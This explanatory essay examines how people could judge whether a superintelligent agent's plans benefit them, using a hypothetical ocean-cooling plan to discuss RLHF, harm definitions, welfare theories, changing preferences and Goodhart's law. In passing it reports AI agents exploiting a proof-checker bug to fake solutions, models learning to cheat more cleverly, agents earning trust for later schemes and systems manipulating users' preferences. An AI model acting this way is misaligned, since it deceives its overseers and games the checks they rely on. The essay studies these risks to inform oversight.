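# Judging whether the actions of an agent more intelligent than human society benefit humans

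## What it means for an agent to be more intelligent than human society

A superintelligent agent is one that outperforms human society as a whole, including its institutions, markets and sciences, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such agent exists as of December 2026, but several leading AI companies intend to build one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described his firm as a superintelligence research company before anything else. If one of these companies succeeds, people will have to decide whether to accept what the agent does or proposes on their behalf. People usually settle such questions by asking someone who understands the matter better than they do, but nobody would understand it better than the agent. How people could still tell whether its actions benefit them is a question for AI safety research that draws on philosophy,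 economics and the theory of computation.

Suppose the agent proposes to cool the planet by releasing a compound of its own design over the Southern Ocean for eleven years, in doses that change every week. It forecasts that average temperatures will fall by one degree with no loss of rainfall anywhere. Chemists can make the compound and confirm that it is stable, but oceanographers cannot work out why the doses vary as they do. The national academies and the large climate modelling centres find no error in the plan but cannot explain why it should work. A council of governments must approve or reject the plan by the end of the year, and rejecting it means another decade of warming.

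Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this position to that of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. A good craftsman of the time could have checked the pipes and joints, but the machine depends on facts about gases and heat that nobody then knew. He might not have recognised the drawing as a way to cool a room, even if its designer had told him. This difficulty is different from that of a very long plan, because a large enough staff can read a million pages.

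### Intelligence and three thresholds

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced them to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model the agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one; an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased will switch. To turn this into a measure, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

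$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The term $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, but it defines intelligence. The definition doesn't restrict how an agent earns its reward or what the reward is for, and both matter a great deal to the council. An agent can score high by any method, including methods that no human would recognise as reasoning, and it can be rewarded for cooling the planet or for something people would hate. We therefore can't infer whether an agent works for society from the fact that it is more intelligent than society.

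"More intelligent than humans" can refer to three different thresholds, the lowest of which is the intelligence of a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, places it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

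The next standard is the best expert in each field. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, calls a machine strongly superhuman in a domain if it beats all humans there by a significant margin. He calls it a superintelligence if it does so in every cognitive domain, or at least plays perfectly where that is possible, as in tic-tac-toe. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a popular scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which ranks AI systems by the share of people they outperform: half, 90 percent, 99 percent or everyone. Its top level is about as demanding as Yudkowsky's standard. But a system that outperforms every individual can still do worse than all of them working together.

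A superintelligent agent is one that is more intelligent than human society working together. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could always win by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. This threshold may still be a little low, since a group of this size is only one research field or one large corporation, while society has all of them, along with the courts, markets and rivalries through which they correct each other.

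The same paper considers a stricter test, which requires the system to do equally well with or without help from a large group of humans. Genewein and colleagues set this test aside, and one of their reasons is relevant to the council. They argue that even if humans could add nothing to the thinking, they would still be needed to get outputs that humans find worthwhile.

Who can check an agent depends on which threshold it has passed. A government can have a specialist supervise an agent with the abilities of a typical person, as it would a junior official. If the agent outperforms every specialist, society can still divide its plan among a hundred institutes, repeat the key experiments, pay a hostile team to look for faults, and wait. If the agent outperforms even these combined efforts, the evaluator (whoever judges the action, whether a person, an institution or people with AI help) is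 always less able than the agent. The capability gap is how much less able the evaluator is on the matter being judged.

### Markets, firms and science

Some human institutions can already do things that no individual can. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. Kuipers (2012) holds that corporations are already intelligent artificial agents and that people should worry about them more than about robots. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as systems for processing information. A price reduces everything that went into making a product to one number, which buyers can act on without knowing the details.

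People judge institutions such as markets and science by their results over long periods, including growth, bankruptcies and whether a second laboratory gets the same answer, rather than by following the reasoning behind those results. They also inspect parts of an institution, as when an auditor reads the accounts, a court makes an engineer testify, or a referee asks for the data. They rely on rivals as well, since a corporation operates among other corporations of its own size, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Its chief executive may also personally face legal penalties.

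This is a decent reason to think that the council's problem is an old one, and Farrell and Shalizi would go further. They regard it as a category error to treat large AI models as future self-motivated agents, because the models resemble libraries and markets, which have no intentions. That seems fair for a model that only answers questions. The argument is less useful for a system trained to pursue goals over days and choose its own means, because such a system can steer towards an outcome whether or not we say it has intentions.

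The comparison is also weak because institutions do well at work that splits into parallel pieces and much worse at work that one mind has to hold as a whole. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against the rest of the world over the internet and won. *Kasparov versus the World* (Nielsen) reports that, by Microsoft's count, more than 5,000 people, from beginners to grandmasters, voted on a typical move. In 2025 some 143,000 players drew a game against Magnus Carlsen (Michigan Public, 2025). Two games prove little, but they fit Arbital's view that pooling people adds little to the level of the strongest player, and that corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design. *Are corporations superintelligent* (AISafety.info) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than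 any present human group.

Institutions also consist of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that a corporation's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders. An investigator can therefore usually find someone who understood each part of a decision. Even a tobacco company's employees would resist a plan that would kill them all. A company also can't make decisions faster than its employees can think, which gives regulators time to catch up. Software has none of these limits. Its owner can speed it up, or copy it a million times with its memories intact. Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, which is more access than any auditor has to an executive's thoughts, but Farrell and Shalizi note that some of the patterns in those numbers may match no human concept.

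### How training builds in human judgement

Developers use human judgement to build current language models, not only to evaluate the finished ones. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable weights. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text, have it predict each next piece, and adjust the weights after every error. They do not specify what the model should know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the network learns its own internal features from the data. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but it is not necessarily truthful or good at doing what a user asks.

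Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows that difference. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared short stretches of a program's behaviour and picked the better one, and the program learned to produce behaviour that the person would prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with 40 contractors. They took three steps:

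1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The team trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the score.

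The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the team fits these numbers so that the chance of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

If one response scores two points higher than another, there is an 88 percent chance that a contractor would prefer it. In the last step, the reward model scores the responses in place of the contractors. Contractors preferred the new model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the original. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values".

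The reward model can only learn which answers people prefer when they look at them. If a contractor misses an error in an answer that looks right, training makes similar answers more likely. The agent thus learns to make errors that its judge misses, and these should increase as the capability gap widens. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote in a 2023 statement quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that existing alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence because they rely on human supervision. Research on helping weaker evaluators is called scalable oversight.

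By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks, had started to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. Programs grade the model's work on many of these tasks. People write or commission those programs, so the grades still indirectly reflect human judgement and human oversights. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued in lectures in November 2026 that these methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

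### The action, its results, the reasoning and the agent

The council could judge four different things when it evaluates the cooling plan. The first is the action, meaning what goes into the ocean, how much, and whether anyone can stop halfway. The second is the results, meaning temperatures, rainfall and fish stocks compared with what would have happened otherwise, most of which nobody will know until long after the vote. The third is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the plan, though an agent can write out an argument that played no part in its choice. The fourth is the agent, meaning its aims, how its developers trained it and how it has behaved before.

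People often judge an agent instead of its action. For example, a patient who cannot assess a prescription assesses the doctor. The two judgments can differ, because a well-meaning agent can make a mistake, and an agent with bad aims can propose a harmless plan, perhaps to earn trust for a later one.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which the verdicts did differ. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and a program checked their proofs. One agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Judged by the recorded results, these agents were solving the problems, but an examination of what they had done showed that they were not. Several other agents noticed, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The human researchers could understand the trick once they knew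 about it, but the council cannot count on being able to do the same.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI far exceeds some of these thresholds on some tasks, but its abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems constructed a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, proposed a formal proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Christiano describes AI as having already automated mathematics and expects it to automate AI research within a year or two, which could set off an intelligence explosion. According to Transformer, Leike, by then at Anthropic, still thought in January 2026 that models "aren't really superhuman yet", but much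 of the work Genewein and colleagues list is more recent. Even so, they wrote that models still lacked some abilities, including learning continuously from experience and making robust decisions in interactive settings.

No system comes close to outperforming human society at nearly everything, so all the evidence on judging such an agent comes from cases where the capability gap is smaller or limited to a single field. The gap is already wide in mathematics, but evaluators there have unusual help because many of the new proofs are written in Lean. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without following the argument. Evaluators have no such program for checking a plan to cool the planet.

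## What counts as a benefit to humans

The benefit of an action is how much better it makes things for humans than a stated alternative would have. That alternative is the baseline. For an action $a$ and a baseline $b$,

$$B(a,b)=\mathbb{E}[V(W_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V(W_b)]$$

Here $W_a$ is the world that follows the action, $W_b$ is the world that follows the baseline, and $V$ measures how good a world is for the people in it. Nobody knows in advance exactly which world will result, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A negative benefit is a harm.

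A superintelligent agent could forecast both worlds better than the council that has to vote on its cooling plan. But skill at forecasting doesn't determine which baseline to use or what $V$ should measure, and the council has to settle those questions before it can use even a perfect forecast to judge whether the plan is a benefit.

### Three baselines for one plan

Suppose average well-being today is 100 on some agreed scale. If the agent does nothing, another decade of warming will lower it to 90. With the cooling plan, it will fall only to 96. The agent also knows of a slower release schedule that would keep it at 98.

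| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Benefit of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction: the agent does nothing | 90 | +6 |
| Status quo: conditions stay as they are today | 100 | −4 |
| Best available alternative: the slower schedule | 98 | −2 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the plan is a benefit in one and a harm in the other two. A council that measured from the status quo would reject any plan that only slows a decline, even though nobody can keep the world at 100. Inaction is a more sensible baseline for a yes-or-no vote, but it is a low bar. An agent with its own aims could pick the plan that suits it best from all those that beat inaction. Comparing the plan with the best available alternative would expose this, but only the agent knows all the alternatives.

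Philosophers usually define harm by the same kind of comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the action with a default action rather than with its absence, because the natural comparison varies. For a new drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice.

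Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead measure harm against a default level of well-being. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in America, where tips are expected, but only fails to benefit one in a country without tipping. In another example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and Bob, the driver, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. No injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. The manufacturer says the car left Bob half a point better off, because it could only hit the fence or do nothing. Bob says it left him half a point worse off, because he would have swerved around the obstacle if it had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues don't take a side, but they show that the two disagree about which options existed. An investigator could test Bob's reflexes,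 but the council would have to ask the agent what else it could have done.

Comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened can also miss harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Because the refugees would have died anyway, the bombing doesn't count as harm under this comparison. By the same reasoning, an agent that foresees disasters could cause any damage that a disaster was about to cause, and none of it would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by defining harm through a comparison with what would have happened if there had been no bomb and the rebels had still killed nobody.

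### The people behind an average

Two actions can have the same average effect and treat individuals very differently. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way 80 percent survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered by themselves, so it harms 10 percent of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility always splits into these two parts:

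$$\text{difference from the default}=\text{expected benefit}-\text{expected harm}$$

This is 30 − 0 percentage points for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. Someone who sees only the survival rates can't tell the treatments apart.

Telling an agent to be cautious doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an uncertain return of about $100. Her AI assistant finds a trade that is certain to add $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes this trade, however strong its dislike, and cancels her investment if the dislike is strong enough. It treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that dislikes causing harm never lowers her expected return.

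Measuring harm person by person has problems of its own. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial usually gives only upper and lower limits on how many people it harms. The council can't run a trial at all, because it has only one planet. They also construct a hypothetical case with three ways to handle latent tuberculosis:

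- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop an extensively drug-resistant form.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth recover without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

They rank the outcomes from death, through the extensively resistant, less resistant and latent forms, to recovery with side effects and then recovery without them. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. This happens because the method counts how many people gain or lose and ignores how much. An agent that proposed reforms one at a time could benefit at least half of a society's members at each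 step and still bring the society to a state that most of them like less than the one they started in. The council should compare each proposal with the starting point as well as with the previous step.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score every outcome and compare averages, which always gives a consistent ranking. But the ranking depends on the scores. One reasonable-looking set of scores puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last. Another set keeps the six outcomes in the same order but reverses the ranking of treatments. Averaging therefore requires a view about how good each outcome is for the person who gets it.

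### What makes a life go well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is good for a person into those based on pleasure, on desires and on a list of goods. A superintelligent agent could satisfy any of these theories in a way that most people would hate.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, while she believes that it is real. An agent that maximised pleasure might connect everyone to such machines for life. Most people would object because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful but mistaken, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it and so do better if they value novels for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia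 of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly on this point. Still, a council should find the reply very convincing before it risks the whole population on it.

On desire theories, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Economists favour this view because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also starts from choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. An agent could addict everyone to such a drug and supply it free, which would give each person an extra satisfied desire every day. One response is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he knows nothing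 of other ways of life. An agent could similarly satisfy a whole population's desires about their lives by keeping them ignorant of the alternatives.

Objective list theories count things such as knowledge and friendship as good for people whether or not they want them. An agent acting on such a theory could assign everyone a demanding course of study and well-matched friends, and take away their televisions. Critics call these theories elitist. Defenders can add autonomy to the list, or count a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. They can also point out that knowing what is good for someone doesn't give anyone the right to force it on her.

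In ordinary life the theories mostly agree. A good friendship is pleasant, people want it, and it is on everyone's list of goods. Likewise, a doctor can treat pneumonia without choosing between the theories. They disagree when somebody pursues one of them to its limit, which a very capable agent could do. The council probably doesn't need to decide which theory is right to judge a plan that lowers temperatures by one degree, but it would need to if it asked the agent to improve human life in general.

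### What people want and what they would want

A man reaches for a glass of bleach that he believes is water. Most people would say that the agent should act on what he would want if he knew what it knows. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton based a theory of well-being on this idea. He held that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Her informed self acts as an adviser because the two selves may have different needs. Someone who speaks perfect French doesn't want French lessons, but she can want her ignorant self to take them.

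David Sobel, another philosopher, raised four objections, which readers debate in the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*:

- There may be many informed versions of a person, and they may give conflicting advice.
- To compare two lives fairly the adviser would have to know both from the inside, but living one would colour her view of the other.
- If she forgot each life before trying the next, she would struggle to compare them at all.
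- She might be so used to a better existence that she thought her actual self better off dead.

One commenter replies to the last objection that the adviser would be reacting to a loss measured from her own position, and that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. If she judged by outcomes instead, she would see improvements to an ordinary life as gains. Another commenter adds that she would recommend making the person more like herself rather than killing them. These are good answers, but the first commenter's reply to the problem of comparing lives is weaker. He says the adviser should judge the lives by her present values instead of living them, since the fact that heroin would make him crave it gives him no reason to take it. That is right about heroin, but the monk's present values also depend on what he has and hasn't seen.

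Connie Rosati raised two more objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that the informed adviser may care about things that don't matter to the actual person. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to hear a friend list one's faults, but a person who lacks empathy may see no reason to follow her advice. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist, because someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have no settled character on which to base a preference for either. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that a more modest theory avoids both objections by asking what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

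That reply works less well with a superintelligent agent. The council could ask what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, but only the agent can answer that, and the council can't check what it says. The council could instead limit the question to facts people can understand, but that would leave out whatever makes the cooling plan work. The same choice arises with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more.

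### When the action changes what people want

People's preferences may change while the agent acts. After eleven years of engineered weather, people who would once have rejected it may approve of it, and the council has to decide whether that approval counts in the plan's favour.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. The usual model adds up rewards from one fixed reward function. Theirs lets the function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the AI's actions can change. If each moment counts as the person judges it at that moment, the total over $H$ steps is

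$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the AI's action. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates this at −100. It turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates it at +100. The system breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have much the same incentive.

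Letting the original Bob judge everything would protect him only if he starts out sceptical. If he already believes the theories, the system will try to keep him believing them, even after he begins to doubt them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, unhappy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge and find a flaw in each.

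| Who judges the outcome | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it works |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become permanent, and the later person may be miserable |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her develop better preferences, and Derek still becomes a poet |
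| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her preferences to develop naturally | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person at each moment, with an AI that looks only one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and can still manipulate her within one step, as clickbait does |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

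They see standard reinforcement learning from human feedback as close to letting the final person judge, because contractors rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

The last row applies the definition of benefit with inaction as the baseline and requires that no version of the person be worse off. It is the safest of the eight, but it would rule out much that people value, because many worthwhile experiences change those who have them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as having a first child, change a person's values in ways she can't foresee. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this to AI assistants, which may keep users from experiences that would help them grow if they hold users to their present values. In its simulations, the population fared worse the more strongly assistants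 relied on users' past preferences, though quickly updating the assistants' picture of users may offset this. The results of any such simulation depend on how people whose values are changing are scored, so they can't settle who should judge. Richard Pettigrew, whose work the paper also uses, would weigh the values of past, present and future selves together, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

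*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, such as those that come from careful thought, from changes that an AI may ignore. This distinction seems sensible among people of similar ability, but it is less reassuring when the agent chooses which true facts people think about, and in what order. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes that an agent should judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, so that it can't score well simply by changing the people who will live with the results. If the agent always uses the values people hold today, though, those values become permanent.

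*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later response to Carroll and colleagues, argues that we can't say what alignment requires until we say which changing preferences should count. This seems right, and the council could at least state which ones count before the plan starts. It could ask people now which changes in their attitudes they would accept and which they would regard as manipulation. Their answers would be as fallible as any other preferences, but the agent's plan wouldn't yet have shaped them.

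### Whose benefit counts

An agent can serve its operator well and still make the world worse. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals and socially aligned if it takes into account everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system succeeds but also makes politics much more polarised, an effect Mark ignores. Anthropic's guidance for its AI model Claude, which appears in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), falls between the two kinds of alignment. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude should weigh how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm would be, and use its judgement.

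Once the council counts everyone, it needs a way to add up gains and losses. Suppose everyone would be at 90 without the cooling plan. With it, nine people in ten rise to 98, and one in ten, mostly in fishing communities, falls to 78. The average is 96, as before. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the net gain is still 6.

Someone who wants the highest total would approve the plan, but someone who judges a society by its worst-off members, as one reading of the philosopher John Rawls suggests, would reject it because the lowest level falls from 90 to 78. Richens and colleagues would let the council count harms more heavily than benefits, and on these numbers the plan breaks even when a unit of harm counts six times as much as a unit of benefit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simpler measure, the harm rate, which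 is the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, here 10 percent. The council could set a maximum harm rate in advance, or ask the agent to add compensation for the fishing communities. Even if the total is favourable, the council still has to decide whether it may impose the loss on people who haven't consented to it.

Including future people makes the benefits harder to add up. Hibbard argues that developers of advanced AI represent the interests of all future humans, but economists usually discount later gains. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a gain a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same gain today. Policies also affect who is born. Over several decades, a plan that changes where people live and work will change which couples meet and when they have children. Most of those children would not have existed without the plan, so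 we can't say that they would have been better or worse off without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

The council could compare whole populations instead of individuals, but it would then have to decide whether the number of people matters. Ten billion people at 96 have a higher average than eleven billion at 90, but a lower total.

Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can construct a complete ranking of outcomes that reflects everyone's welfare, but they argue that a partial ranking is possible and that AI systems should follow it. Almost any rule ranks a famine below a good harvest, so the council could judge an action that prevents famine and hurts nobody without settling most of these disputes. The cooling plan is harder to judge because reasonable rules rank it differently, even when applied to the same forecast.

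## Stating human values so that a more capable agent can act on them

Even if the council has settled what counts as a benefit, it still has to make that the agent's aim, through instructions or training, so that pursuing it gives people what they value. This is called value specification. An omission in the specification may do little damage if the agent is too weak to change much, but can be disastrous if the agent is strong.

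### Why a stronger agent can do worse with the same target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, exam results are some indication of what pupils know until a school starts teaching to the exam.

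One cause is luck. Suppose an agent ranks plans by a score that equals each plan's true value plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then only about half of the top plan's lead in score over an average plan is real. This is disappointing but not dangerous, since a wider search still finds better plans. The other cause is more serious. People choose a measure because it has matched what they want under the conditions they have seen, but a stronger agent can create conditions that nobody has seen, where the measure may no longer match.

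Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this leads to a loss. In their model people value several features of the world, but the agent's target mentions only some of them. A version with two goods shows the effect. A valley has 100 units of water, which can go to farms ($f$) or stay in the river for fishing ($r$). People value both, and each extra unit adds less than the one before:

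$$U=\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{r},\qquad f+r=100$$

The farms start with 4 units, and the valley's government tells an agent to maximise the harvest.

| Water for farms | Water left in the river | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A weak agent that can move only 46 units leaves people better off, so the government would reasonably conclude that it had chosen a good target. A stronger agent with the same target empties the river and leaves people worse off than before it acted. The loss stops at 10.0 only because the river is then empty. If value depended on the logarithms of the two amounts instead, each halving of the river would reduce value by the same amount, and the loss would have no limit.

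Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind. Whatever level of utility we name, the agent eventually pushes people below it, under these assumptions:

- People want more of every feature they value, and their utility has no sudden jumps.
- Resources are limited, so the features eventually trade off against each other.
- The target leaves out at least one feature and always rises with the ones it includes.
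- The agent pushes the target as high as it will go, and nobody changes the target in the meantime.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

In the paper's example, a company runs a recommendation system and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system first creates value and then destroys it, whichever two of these the company tells it to optimize.

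A superintelligent agent might get round the limit on resources, for example by desalinating the sea, but this would help less than it seems. The agent would still send the river's water to the farms along with the desalinated water, because it could turn anything left over into a little more of what it is after. If the world settles into a stable state under such a target, every omitted feature therefore ends up at its minimum.

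The assumption that nobody changes the target is easier to drop, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens without it. At the start, another unit of water is worth about 0.25 to people on the farms and 0.05 in the river, so the government should make the harvest the agent's target. Once the farms and the river have 50 units each, another unit is worth the same in either place, and the government should tell the agent to stop. Changing the target in this way steadily improves outcomes if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent may waste things, it could wreck something the target leaves out for a trivial gain, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once.

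They also consider an agent that holds constant every feature people left out of its target. Its gains on the target are then real gains, but the agent has to know what those features are.

Both remedies are harder to use on the cooling plan. The council named temperature and rainfall. To retarget the agent in time, the council would have to notice damage to something it hadn't thought to name, perhaps in an ocean whose chemistry only the agent understands.

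### Writing the values down

The best-known written rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's stories. His robots must not harm humans or allow them to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) explains why such rules fail. Rules can conflict, and they don't cover every situation. Even a single rule against harm can be impossible to follow if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. The cooling plan is an example, since fishing communities lose if it goes ahead and almost everyone else loses if it doesn't.

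Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine a Golem Genie, which will enforce one set of moral principles across the universe for ever. It is immensely powerful and takes its instructions literally. If someone tells it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Adding rules to restrain it doesn't help much. If the rules are separate from its goals, it will treat them as obstacles and look for ways around them, with worse results than when a lawyer exploits loopholes. If the rules are part of its goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human" exactly.

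The part about literalness applies less to current language models, which have learned from human writing what people ordinarily mean by "harm" without a programmer defining it. Developers can therefore write their specifications in plain English. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi agrees that language models are good at doing what people mean, but doubts that this ultimately avoids the trouble in Asimov's stories. A model can also know what people mean without aiming to do it, and the wording of a specification can't change that.

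On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason: more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. There are now five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

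- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the rest, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Minimising harm means respecting firm safety limits and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- Human agency means leaving people better able to see what their options are and to make their own decisions.
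- Care means considering the situation of everyone the work touches, keeping to social and professional norms, and being reliable.

OpenAI does not want its models to decide for people what is good for them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes the company's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model can warn a user that she may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. It may give the advice that a better-informed version of her would give, but she makes the final decision. OpenAI also asks its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own.

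This seems wise, but it doesn't help the council much with its vote. An agent that followed the Model Spec perfectly could still propose a bad cooling plan that it believed was good. It would describe the plan honestly, list the side effects it foresaw and wait for instructions.

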